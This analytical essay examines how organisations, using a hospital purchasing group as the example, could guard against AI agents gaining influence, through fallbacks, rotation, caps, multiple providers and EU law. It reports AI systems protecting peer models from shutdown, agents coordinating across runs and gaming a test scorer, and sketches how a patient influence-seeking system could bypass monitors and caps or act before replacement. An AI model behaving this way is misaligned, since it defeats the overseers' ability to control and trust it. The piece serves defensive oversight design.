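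Written instructions are cheaper than practice, but they can't replace it. Bainbridge notes that procedures never cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. Six of Casner's 16 pilots failed to fly a heading even though it was published on the chart in front of them. The group could test its purchasing guide by having a newly hired buyer place twenty orders with it, then correcting the steps where she gets stuck.

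### When people could never have done the work

None of this helps if AI does something that no human team could do. Suppose the agents forecast each ward's needs from its admissions and replan deliveries to 400 wards every ten minutes. The group's buyers could not take over that job, however well they were trained. The fallback would then have to be something less than doing the same work by hand.

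The group could fall back on an older model that it has already tested. That model could handle the volume, and the group could keep it ready by giving it a sample of orders every month. But the developer may withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the group would then lose access unless it had its own copy of the weights. An older model from the same lineage may also have the fault that made the group remove the newer one. This fallback is therefore more useful after a bad upgrade than when the group no longer trusts the developer's models.

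A simpler service gives people more control. The hospital group could return to fixed weekly deliveries, a shorter list of products and a rule to reorder saline when stock falls below a set level. Buyers could understand and correct such a system. The hospitals would keep running, though deliveries would cost more and shortages would be more common. Pentagon staff made a similar change when they lost Claude and went back to Excel.

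Sometimes the best fallback is to stop. A hospital can suspend new equipment leases for a month without much harm. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. If a failure unfolds within seconds, people can't react in time, so the response has to be automatic. Where no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, she concludes that engineers should not build the process. The hospital group could apply the same rule before giving its agents a new task. If it can't name an older model, a simpler service or a safe stop that it would accept as a fallback, it would limit the task to work its people can do.

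That decision is easiest to make early, because an organisation adapts to the better service. When deliveries arrive every few hours, wards need little storage, and managers will want to turn the storerooms into treatment rooms. After that, the buyers might still know how to run weekly deliveries, but the hospitals would have nowhere to put the supplies. Keeping weekly deliveries as a fallback would mean leaving some storerooms half empty for years.

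## What would the safeguards cost together, and would organisations keep to them?

A hospital group that keeps storerooms half empty for years is paying for a fallback it may never need. It might also pay a second developer, inspect each new set of agents and have its buyers choose some suppliers by themselves. The total cost differs from the sum of the separate costs because some safeguards overlap and others interfere with each other.

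### How the safeguards affect one another

Rotation is easier with a second provider. While the group replaces one developer's agents, the other developer's agents can keep ordering gloves, which gives the buyers time to inspect what the old agents did. A working human fallback also gives the buyers time, and it makes the end date believable. A cap on the agents' share of decisions supports the fallback, because the buyers get practice by handling the purchases that the agents aren't allowed to decide.

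Frequent rotation, however, gives reviewers less experience with each agent. Buyers learn over time which of an agent's rankings need checking. If that takes three months, they spend an eighth of a two-year term learning, but half of a six-month term. Staggering the replacements helps. If each developer's agents serve for a year and the group replaces one set every six months, the buyers always know at least one set well.

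A second provider also brings a second set of permissions to write, renew and police. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, similarly warns in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that having too many AI suppliers can make a bank's systems hard to manage, although its main concern is reliance on too few.

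### A light and a strict package

The figures in this comparison are invented and only illustrate where the money might go. Suppose the agents save the group €2 million a year, half in staff time and half by choosing better suppliers, which saves €200 on each of 5,000 purchases.

| | Light package | Strict package |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | One | Two |
| Replacement | All agents every two years | One developer's agents every six months |
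| Purchases that buyers settle without the agents | None | 1,000 a year, chosen by lottery |
| Drills without agents | Two a year, one day each | Two a year, two days each |
| Renewal of permissions | Yearly | Every 90 days |
| Stock of critical supplies | As now | Two extra weeks |
| Extra staff time per year | 384 hours | 3,012 hours |
| Purchases that wait for a person | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of worse choices per year | €10,000 | €215,000 |
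| Total cost per year | €29,000 | €586,000 |

Replacing a set of agents takes 400 hours of staff time in the light package and 250 in the strict one, because the other developer's agents can cover during the replacement. Staff cost €50 an hour. For two weeks after each replacement, the new agents work without the old notes and lose €100 per purchase. The strict package also includes €150,000 in fees for the second developer and €70,000 in interest on the extra stock.

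In both packages the director checks 500 purchases a year, which she already had time to do. With agents from two developers, she can use that time better, because the agents disagree on about 400 of the 4,000 purchases left to them. She can check all of those and another 100 at random.

The light package costs less than 2% of what the agents save, and the strict one about 29%. About half of the strict package's cost comes from the 1,000 purchases that buyers settle by themselves, which take €100,000 of their time and lose €200,000 through worse choices. A finance office looking for savings would start by cutting these purchases. That would be sensible if the group only wanted to keep buyers in practice, because four more two-day drills a year would do so for €32,000. The purchases are worth their cost only if the group also wants to limit how much the agents decide, or to learn what people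 would have bought without them.

Whether the strict package pays for itself depends on how often the group expects to lose its agents suddenly. Suppose such a loss would cost €6 million with the light package and €1 million with the strict one. The strict package costs €557,000 more a year, so it pays for itself if these losses happen more often than about once every nine years. But this counts only the group's own losses. If small suppliers close, or every hospital in the region comes to rely on the same model, other people bear much of the cost. Even a careful group would then spend less on limits than is best for everyone.

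### Why competition wears limits down

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for treating limits on AI mostly as stopgaps: limits often mean giving up something of value, the incentive to evade a limit grows with that value, and limits work much less well if only some adopt them. Their argument also depends on a mostly unstated assumption that organisations can evade a limit without serious consequences.

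The hospital's figures support the first premise, although a limit that catches an expensive mistake can save money. The second follows from simple arithmetic. Let *v* be the yearly value that a limit gives up, *p* the chance that an inspector catches an organisation ignoring it, and *F* the penalty. Ignoring the limit pays if

*v* > *pF*

If inspectors catch one offender in five each year, a penalty above €145,000 is enough to deter organisations from dropping the light package, but the strict package requires a penalty above €2.9 million.

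Evasion may be hard to detect, and it does not require anyone to intend harm. A buyer who is assigned a purchase by the lottery can save an hour by glancing at the agents' ranking, and the records will still show that a person chose the supplier. Managers can also save time by labelling more orders urgent so that they skip the lottery. Claude Code's users approved whole classes of commands in advance for much the same reason.

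Pressure from rivals varies more between organisations than the argument implies. The hospital group spends €300,000 a day on supplies, or about €110 million a year, so the strict package adds roughly half a percent to that bill. Most patients also choose a hospital because it is near. A trading firm, however, could lose its business within weeks if it waited for a person to approve each order.

The law also causes part of the disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people face minimum wages, social security contributions and safety standards, while AI systems bring few equivalent costs. A human buyer who did the work as well and as cheaply as an agent, before taxes, would still cost the group more. Governments could change this difference in cost without making the agents worse.

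### Paying for resilience

One reply is that organisations already pay for protection they rarely use. Hospitals keep emergency generators, and few managers propose selling them after a long period without a power cut. Failures at suppliers are common enough to justify some spending on protection. In *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, Walker (2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the computer failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's rules for financial firms.

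Customers might reward an organisation for keeping control of its AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a hospital or bank can use AI in important decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards. A supplier would therefore sell more if its system came with clear records and a tested way to stop it. They concede that this won't happen automatically, and that a company that goes first gains nothing if buyers don't ask for these features. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in such a market.

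Resilience is also a narrower aim than limiting influence, since an organisation that can switch developers in an afternoon may still let AI agents decide every purchase. An organisation that wanted only resilience would therefore pay for a second provider and some drills, but would have no reason to cap the agents' share of decisions or retire a system that works.

### Binding every competitor at once

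A law that applied to every hospital group would remove the disadvantage of going first. Each group could still gain by cheating, so someone would have to inspect them, but no group would have to cheat to keep up. This works best where rivals share a government, as hospitals usually do. States have no shared government, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have lost the most influence.

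Competitors can also bind themselves by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers sign one that lets outsiders stop certain training runs and releases. These powers would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. Many treaties work this way, so that no country takes on the burden alone. Hospital groups could sign a similar contract to cap their agents' share of purchases. The researchers admit that such a contract binds only those willing to sign, and a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work abroad. They therefore treat the contract as a step towards a law.

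### What the law requires so far

The legal duty closest to planned replacement applies to financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, covers the computer services that banks, insurers and similar firms buy. Article 28(8), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires an exit strategy for every service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy has to allow for the supplier failing, its service getting worse or the contract ending. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), an exit must not disrupt the firm's business, keep it from meeting its regulatory duties, or harm the continuity and quality of its services.

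DORA also lets European regulators inspect the most important suppliers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that regulators designated 19 such suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. At a conference on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

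The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the requirement does not apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both articles. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices.

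Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected. So even a rule that binds every competitor can weaken when they all find it expensive. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude moved in much the same way.

The same regulation gives some organisations a reason not to rotate. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly, so keeping an old system may be cheaper than replacing it with one that has to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their developers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design stays the same.

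The hospital's purchasing agents would probably escape the oversight duty, since buying supplies is not among the listed uses. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, also says that AI used solely for efficiency or automation, outside safety matters, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A failure to order saline could endanger patients, but the agents are not part of a medical device or another regulated product. The group would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, though the amendment softened this duty so that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. Training staff to use the agents well would also not teach them to buy supplies without the agents.

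Financial authorities have gone furthest in studying dependence on a few AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most collected data on AI use, but their monitoring of the risks was at an early stage. The board's report notes that financial firms often must either use a leading developer's generative AI model or go without one, because building their own costs too much. It suggests measuring how critical each supplier is and how easily a firm could replace it, but its recommendations are not binding. In 2026 the board consulted on 12 principles for responsible AI adoption, according to Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation.

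Meanwhile, dependence on AI has kept growing. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) draws its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes) reports that European Central Bank research published in November found that firms using AI for different tasks can still share the same risks. The ECB recommends that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* (Paperjam).

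American authorities are divided. New York's regulator wants firms to find out where several critical functions depend on one provider, which was not in its earlier guidance (Pape (2026), in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*). Federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

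None of these rules or recommendations limits how long an AI system may stay in service, caps the share of decisions AI may make, or requires an organisation to keep enough people who could do the work unaided. A bank needs a plan for leaving its supplier, but it may stay with that supplier for thirty years, and the plan may simply be to switch to another AI company. The AI Act comes closest to the staffing requirement because it calls for trained overseers, but someone competent to stop a system may not be able to do its work.

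### Could holding back be the greater mistake?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Davidson rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI, one that reliably serves human interests, could do better in all three respects. It might even increase people's effective control over events, and refusing to hand over decisions to it could be "a grave mistake".

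The hospital group's figures partly support this objection. The €586,000 it spends on the strict package would pay for roughly ten nurses. If the agents are trustworthy, patients lose that care to guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

Davidson also thinks that gradual problems leave time to respond. A sudden takeover might be irreversible before anyone understood it, which is a reason to prepare now. A slow loss of influence would become clearer as it happened, and people with help from powerful AI could deal with it better than they can today. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few states and developers lead the field, so coordination may not be very hard. Davidson considers the disempowerment of everyone, including leaders, about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

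Much of this depends on alignment. Davidson opposes keeping people in charge once there is "strong evidence of deep alignment", but is much more sympathetic to Kulveit and colleagues' worry if developers have not solved alignment. Nobody has such evidence for today's systems, so the objection is a weak reason to do without limits now. It is a good reason to decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting a limit.

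The claim about time faces a separate difficulty, because dependence can reduce people's ability to respond while they are still learning about the problem. Suppose an experienced buyer can train one newcomer at a time, and training takes two years. A group that has five experienced buyers left when it notices its mistake can have ten in two years. With two left, it has four after two years and eight after four, so it doesn't reach ten until the sixth year, assuming nobody retires. With none left, it has to hire from other hospitals, which may have made the same cuts.

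People may also lose the wish to respond. Davidson sketches the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment and finds it more convincing than expected. In that version, people who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify their actions, and the cautious become a shrinking minority. Help from AI would also be less useful, because the group would have to ask the agents it depends on, or others with similar faults, whether it depends on them too much.

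The two possible mistakes also take different amounts of time to correct. If good evidence of alignment arrives, the hospital group can lift its spending cap in an afternoon, having lost some savings in the meantime. But if it has let its last buyers go and the agents turn out to be untrustworthy, it needs years to recover. This is a reason to protect what is slow to rebuild, such as skilled buyers and storage space, and to be more relaxed about spending limits that the group can tighten again the same day.

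## Would these safeguards work against a patient strategic system?

The hospital group can tighten a spending limit the same day, but only if somebody sees a reason to. When influence grows by drift, a bad contract or a complaint from a ward will usually provide that reason. A patient strategic system would avoid providing one, because it behaves well in order to gain influence. Safeguards against it therefore have to work even while the agents' purchasing record looks excellent.

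### Why term limits restrain people

Term limits restrain presidents partly because presidents want to hold the office themselves and differ from their successors. Even a hand-picked successor may stop obeying once he has the job. So a president who makes the office more powerful in his last year is mostly helping somebody else, perhaps a rival.

Neither reason has to apply to an AI system. Suppose that, through some accident of training, the purchasing agents have the goal of sending as much of the hospitals' money as possible to fully automated suppliers. If their replacements have the same goal, the old agents lose nothing they care about by leaving.

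How well these safeguards work depends a lot on whether a system's goals concern itself or the world. Copies of a model compete with each other if each wants a high score for itself, even though they have the same weights. Models from different developers can work toward the same outcome without knowing about each other, for example if both want money to reach automated suppliers. Shared weights make shared goals more likely but don't guarantee them.

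### Investing in a successor

A simple condition, which is only an illustration and does not come from the literature, shows when rotation would restrain such a system. Let *V* be the value of the influence that a successor would gain if the present system prepared the ground for it. Let *c* be what the preparation costs the present system, including the risk that somebody notices. Finally, let *w* be the weight that the present system puts on its successor's success, where 0 means that it doesn't care and 1 means that it cares as much as about its own. The system invests in its successor's influence if

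*w* × *V* > *c*

For example, suppose an agent could write a contract template that subtly favours automated suppliers. The next agent would gain 100 points from the template, and the present one would lose 20, mostly because a buyer might spot the bias. The agent writes it if *w* is above 0.2. Rotation removes the motive if *w* is 0, since the whole benefit comes after the agent has left, but it has no effect on the motive if *w* is 1, because the agent then prepares for its successor just as it would have for itself.

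Even at *w* = 0, the agent has a reason to gain influence that it can use before its term ends. *w* could also be negative, if the successor wants the opposite of what the agent wants. The agent would then have a reason to leave the files in a mess, and the hospital would lose notes it needs.

The group can also lower the expected value of writing a template and raise its cost. If it throws away half of the old templates at every change, the expected value falls to 50, and an agent will write one only if its *w* exceeds 0.4. If closer inspection also doubles the cost to 40, *w* has to exceed 0.8. An agent with *w* = 1 would still write the template, because 50 is more than 40. Against such an agent, rotation helps only because old templates are inspected and cleared out when it happens.

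### How people who leave can still cooperate

Game theorists have studied when people with short careers will work for an organisation's future. An employee gains nothing from working hard on their last day. If all employees leave together, nobody works that day, so nobody can use it to reward or punish what colleagues did the day before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so nobody cooperates at any point.

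Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that this changes if the organisation continues forever, even though each member leaves. Suppose each partner in a law firm spends one year as a junior, doing most of the work, and the next as a senior. A junior works hard because next year's junior will work for her only if she does. A senior can relax because nobody can punish her after she leaves. This is one way to understand Cremer's result that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

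More generally, Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* that almost any arrangement that benefits all the members can last if they serve and overlap with one another for long enough.

Alesina and Spear applied similar reasoning to politics in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (1988). A politician in his last term has no election left to win, so he could ignore the voters. But the younger members of his party still need those voters, so they have a reason to reward him for restraint, and the reward gives him a reason to comply.

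Members in these models don't have to care about each other, because each does a favour in order to receive one later. People find it hard to keep such chains going. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) had students in Tilburg choose one after another between A and B. Choosing A lowered a player's own earnings but raised the previous player's, much as workers' contributions support pensioners. Each player earned 50 guilders if everyone chose A and 30 if everyone chose B. A player who chose B earned 70 if the next player chose A, while a player who chose A earned only 15 if the next player chose B.

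Taken by itself, B always gives a player more. But suppose each player chooses A only if everybody before them did. A player who switches to B then gets 30 instead of 50, so A becomes the better choice. This works only if players know all the earlier choices and nobody knows who will be last.

In the experiment, players chose A only 16% of the time. When the researchers passed on a recommendation to follow the rule, the share rose to 37%. Even then, 42% of players planned to choose B whatever happened. In simulations of longer chains, cooperation among the advised players soon fell to 7%, because a single choice of B made everyone who followed the strict rule choose B too.

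Overlap may also matter less in practice than in Kandori's theorem. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (Xu and Potters, 2018) compared pairs whose members left one at a time with pairs whose members left together. Newcomers who joined a remaining member did respond to the history, but the experiment found at best weak support for the idea that overlap increases cooperation. The suggestion that the hospital group stagger its replacements, so that buyers always know one set of agents well, would create overlap. This seems a small risk among people, but two AI agents can exchange all their notes in seconds.

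*Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004) has the model closest to replacing one AI agent with another. Each member takes over from a predecessor with the same preferences, remembers nothing from before, and relies on what the predecessor reports. Without memory, cooperation fails in many games where it could otherwise last. If sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, a general result like Kandori's holds again only if members care to some extent about their successors, because otherwise a departing member has no reason to send one. The main result requires messages to be public, and either the loss from sending them must be small enough or members must care enough about their successors.

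In Lagunoff and Matsui's model, the weight that members put on their successors plays the same role as *w*. Members need it even though they have the same preferences as their successors, because each prefers her own gain to her successor's. But unless the punishments have a special structure, caring about successors may destroy cooperation that would otherwise have been possible, presumably because a member who cares about her successor won't carry out a punishment that hurts him.

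### What a plan across several AI systems would need

A plan that continued through several sets of purchasing agents would need common goals, successors that recognise what their predecessors were doing, and information that survives each change. Common goals matter most because they make the chain of favours unnecessary. New agents that share the goal of sending money to automated suppliers will finish what the old ones started without any reward or threat. If each agent instead pursued its own benefit, the plan would depend on the kind of arrangement that the students in Tilburg mostly failed to keep up.

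New agents will find it hard to recognize what their predecessors set up. They may find an odd clause in a contract template, not know why it is there and delete it. Copies of the same model have an advantage, since each can consider what it would have done in its predecessor's place. But some influence lasts even if the new agents don't recognize it. For example, a ten-year contract keeps paying an automated supplier regardless of which agents manage it.

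The group has the most control over information. Steps that reduce carry-over under drift, such as deleting the old agents' notes, also leave a patient strategic system's successor with less information to use. The group can therefore find these steps worthwhile even if it doesn't believe such systems exist.

### Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove once they existed. One reason is that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test can make things worse, because an influence-seeking system will study whatever standard people apply and try to meet it.

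Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 models seek influence. A yearly review keeps 98% of them but only 80% of the others, because the influence-seekers study the review and make fewer awkward mistakes. After ten reviews, about four influence-seekers and ten other models remain, so the influence-seekers' share has risen from 5% to 29%. The group would have seemed to be getting safer, because every review removed some models that had performed badly. If the review instead kept 80% of the influence-seekers and 98% of the others, the influence-seekers' share would fall below 1%. More reviews help only if they remove influence-seekers at a higher rate than other models.

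A fixed end date has an advantage here over dismissal for cause, which lets agents stay for as long as they seem trustworthy. If all agents leave after two years, good behaviour cannot extend their term. It can still earn them higher spending limits, though, and the group has to choose the next agents, probably by picking the ones that looked best in a trial.

The other reason is that suppressing influence-seeking requires what Christiano calls an epistemic advantage, meaning that the people or programs doing this must understand the situation better than the system does. A system that can outthink its monitors can avoid them and perhaps take them over. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to monitor them, and training may push those monitors to seek influence too. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a similar warning from a scientific panel set up by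 the UN General Assembly, which said that today's safeguards may not hold once systems can understand and plan around them.

Christiano (2023) adds in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that punishing bad behaviour may not remove it. If people catch a system misbehaving and train it not to, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody will catch it. Either would have avoided the punishment, and he considers it very unclear which one training produces. He doesn't regard automated monitoring as hopeless, though, because he expects that even a good outcome would involve good AI keeping bad AI in check.

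People have some advantages that don't depend on being cleverer than the system. The hospital group decides what its agents see. It can give a copy of an agent the same purchase a thousand times with small changes, which no employer could do with a human buyer, and it can mix invented purchases with real ones. An agent that misbehaves only when it matters must first work out which purchases are real. This advantage shrinks as models get better at recognising tests, but it means a more capable system doesn't automatically get past the safeguards.

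### Acting before the end date

Rotation could also make a system act sooner. Suppose the purchasing agents could sign a batch of ten-year contracts with automated suppliers. The chance that nobody would challenge the contracts is 10% today, but would be 60% in two years, when the group trusts the agents more. Ignoring the consequences of failure, an agent that expects to stay will wait, while one that expects to be replaced before then has a reason to act now.

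If the group is going to replace the agent before then, everything depends on the chance that its successor will want the same thing. Let *p* be the chance of success now, *q* the chance later, and *s* the chance that whoever is in service later shares the goal. The agent acts now if

*p* > *s* × *q*

If *s* is 80%, waiting gives the agent a 48% chance, so it stays patient. If *s* is below about 17%, it does better by acting now. An agent therefore has more reason to act before it leaves when the group more thoroughly breaks the link between successive sets of agents.

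For a hospital, that may be a good exchange. An attempt with a 10% chance of success usually fails, and the group learns what kind of agents it has while the damage they can do is still limited. It would be a much worse exchange for a system that ran a country's power grid, where even a failed attempt could kill people. *What failure looks like* gives the example of an automated police system that starts seizing resources and resisting removal after people detect its bad behaviour.

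Small failures don't always give a useful warning either. Christiano points out that if people become good at stopping them early, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades everybody to act.

The group can make the last weeks of a term harder to exploit. It could forbid agents from signing contracts longer than a year during the final three months, and lower their spending limit step by step as the end approaches. It could also announce a three-month window and draw the exact end date by lot, although an agent that cannot time its last action might act earlier.

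Another possibility is to give the system less to lose from removal. Anthropic tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers. A system that mainly wants to keep existing would then have less reason to resist retirement. Preservation would not satisfy a system that wants to achieve something in the world, unless it expected somebody to bring it back into use, as Russia's constitution let Putin return to the presidency.

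### What current models have done

Some recent findings suggest that AI systems can act for one another's benefit. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight leading models in the study acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, researchers at Google DeepMind concluded in March 2026 that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing, and companies almost never write such prompts. Dawn Song, who led the study of models protecting one another, says, however, that her prompts contained no such language.

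Song's team doesn't know why the models behaved as they did. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm, or they may have had a real preference for preserving other models. The cause hardly matters for a single decision, since an agent that inflates another's grade misleads the hospital either way. But it matters a lot over several years, because a model playing a role may drop it when the situation changes, while a model with a stable goal would keep pursuing it.

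The OpenAI incident of July 2026 provides evidence on this question from outside a planned experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company had meant to keep apart shared discoveries and continued work that others had left unfinished. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents passed on what they knew as their own runs were ending, and that some accepted being worse off themselves to help others. These agents behaved as if *w* was above zero.

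But as far as anyone can tell, the agents weren't pursuing a long-term strategy. They were trying to beat an automated test scorer, and they very rarely reasoned about how to avoid being noticed by people. OpenAI traces the communication to training in which agents were supposed to work together, and the cheating to training that had rewarded shortcuts. Agents can therefore help their successors without having a long-term strategy. The agents also had similar tasks and mostly ran on the same model, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they would help a successor with a different job or from another developer.

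The investigation illustrates the problem of epistemic advantage. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

People had also missed early signs. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in May, but the managers who responded to a related problem in July didn't know what it meant. This was an ordinary communication failure, and the agents were hardly trying to hide from people.

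Nobody knows how likely patient strategic systems are. In his 2023 talk, Christiano called it very plausible that experiments would show that the worry is unfounded. If the problem is real, he expected clear experimental evidence before any disaster. In the earlier essay, he thought it possible, though less likely, that training would produce influence-seeking almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

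Some people who work on the problem are very worried. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That figure is one person's judgement and covers more than the risk from patient strategic systems.

### Rotation and replacement

Rotation still has some value even if a system cares about its successor. It gives people a regular chance to review the old agents' work, and it ends any plan that depends on the same agents staying in place. It fails if the new agents have the same goal and inherit enough to keep pursuing it. A new version from the same developer is the most likely to meet both conditions.

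The hospital group could estimate *w* with an experiment. Before a change of agents, it could randomly assign half of its 400 wards to a later version of the same model and the other half to human buyers. It would truthfully tell the current agents who would replace them, then compare what they left behind. If agents that expected a similar successor signed more long-term contracts, or wrote templates that only a similar model could use well, they would be acting as if they cared who followed them.

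A difference between the two groups of wards would not reveal the motive, because an agent might innocently write notes to suit its reader. The group would have to check whether the extra work helped the hospital or only the next agents. Finding no difference would prove even less, since a system that suspected a test could behave the same way in both groups.

Replacing the agents with another developer's model should lower *w*, and replacing them with people should lower it further. Neither is certain to bring it to zero. Developers train their models by similar methods, and Christiano's argument about selection applies to all of them. The purchases that human buyers settle by lottery would help reveal a bias the models share. If two developers' agents both favour automated suppliers more than the buyers do, and nobody can find a reason in price or quality, the models share either an error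 or a goal. The group should stop relying on them for those purchases, whichever it is.

### Several providers and divided powers

A second developer's agents might expose what the first developer's agents are doing. They would have a reason to do so if removing their rival gave them more influence, but both would miss some faults because their errors are correlated. Two systems with different goals could also agree to ignore each other's favouritism towards certain suppliers. Preventing them from exchanging messages makes such a deal harder, although the agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate that nobody had intended.

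The findings on models that protect one another suggest that an agent may grade another honestly only until it learns that a bad grade will lead to the other's removal. The group could test this by planting known mistakes in rankings made by one developer's agents and asking the other developer's agents to review them. In only some of the reviews, it would mention that a poor result could end the ranking agents' service. If the reviewers report fewer mistakes when removal is at stake, the group should stop using them to decide which agents stay. In any case, it would be sensible not to tell reviewing agents what their grades are for.

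Dividing powers among copies of one model offers the least protection, because the copies probably share any hidden goal. If the hospital became less vigilant because it had an auditor, it would be worse off than with no auditor at all.

Suppliers that lost bids, nurses and ordinary software offer more protection, because they don't share the agents' goals. A patient strategic system would have to get past each of them separately. It might do that by making each complaint look minor, so somebody should review all the complaints together. The reviewer might then find that most come from suppliers with human staff, a pattern that no single complaint would reveal.

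### Caps and human fallback

An authority cap that the ordering system enforces works the same whether *w* is 0 or 1, as long as the agents can't bypass the software. The agents at OpenAI got past controls that should have isolated them from the internet, so the group should pay outside security testers to attack its ordering system before it relies on the cap.

A patient strategic system would probably stay well below the cap, save the hospital money and wait for the tired director to raise it. The cap fails most easily through the procedure for changing it, so the group should base any increase on evidence that doesn't come from the agents, such as the buyers' own lottery purchases.

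The group could also keep a list of every permission the agents ask for. Under drift, requests should match what the work needs, so agents would ask for access to the saline catalogue when saline runs short. A system that wants to become hard to remove would more often ask for things the work doesn't need, such as control over its own logs or over the list of supplier contacts. The list would expose a clumsy system, but a more careful one might avoid making such requests.

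Human fallback works differently, by delaying the point at which a strategic system would stop cooperating. In *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking systems reach that point once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure, because the systems then gain more by taking control. If a hospital group can run its purchasing without agents, that point comes later, and a patient strategic system has to keep doing useful work until then. The group benefits from that work even if it never learns whether its system is strategic.

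One group's buyers cannot protect it from a failure that affects everybody. If similar agents run the suppliers, the lorries and the power grid, and they all fail together, even ten good buyers will have nobody to order from. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without a deliberate, large-scale and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. He also expects it to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery will first become impossible under those conditions. The group should therefore hold some of its drills when conditions are bad, since a drill in normal conditions is little evidence that the buyers could cope in a flu epidemic with the telephones down.

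A patient strategic system would also have a reason to let the fallback decay. It could be so reliable that drills seem a waste of time, or it could recommend cutting buyers and storerooms to save money. The group could check the recommendations by listing every cut the agents have proposed over two years and having the finance office estimate the savings independently. An agent aiming only to save money would propose some of the same cuts, since spare buyers and half-empty storerooms are expensive. But it would propose equally large cuts elsewhere just as readily, and it would not overstate the savings from cuts that make it harder to replace.
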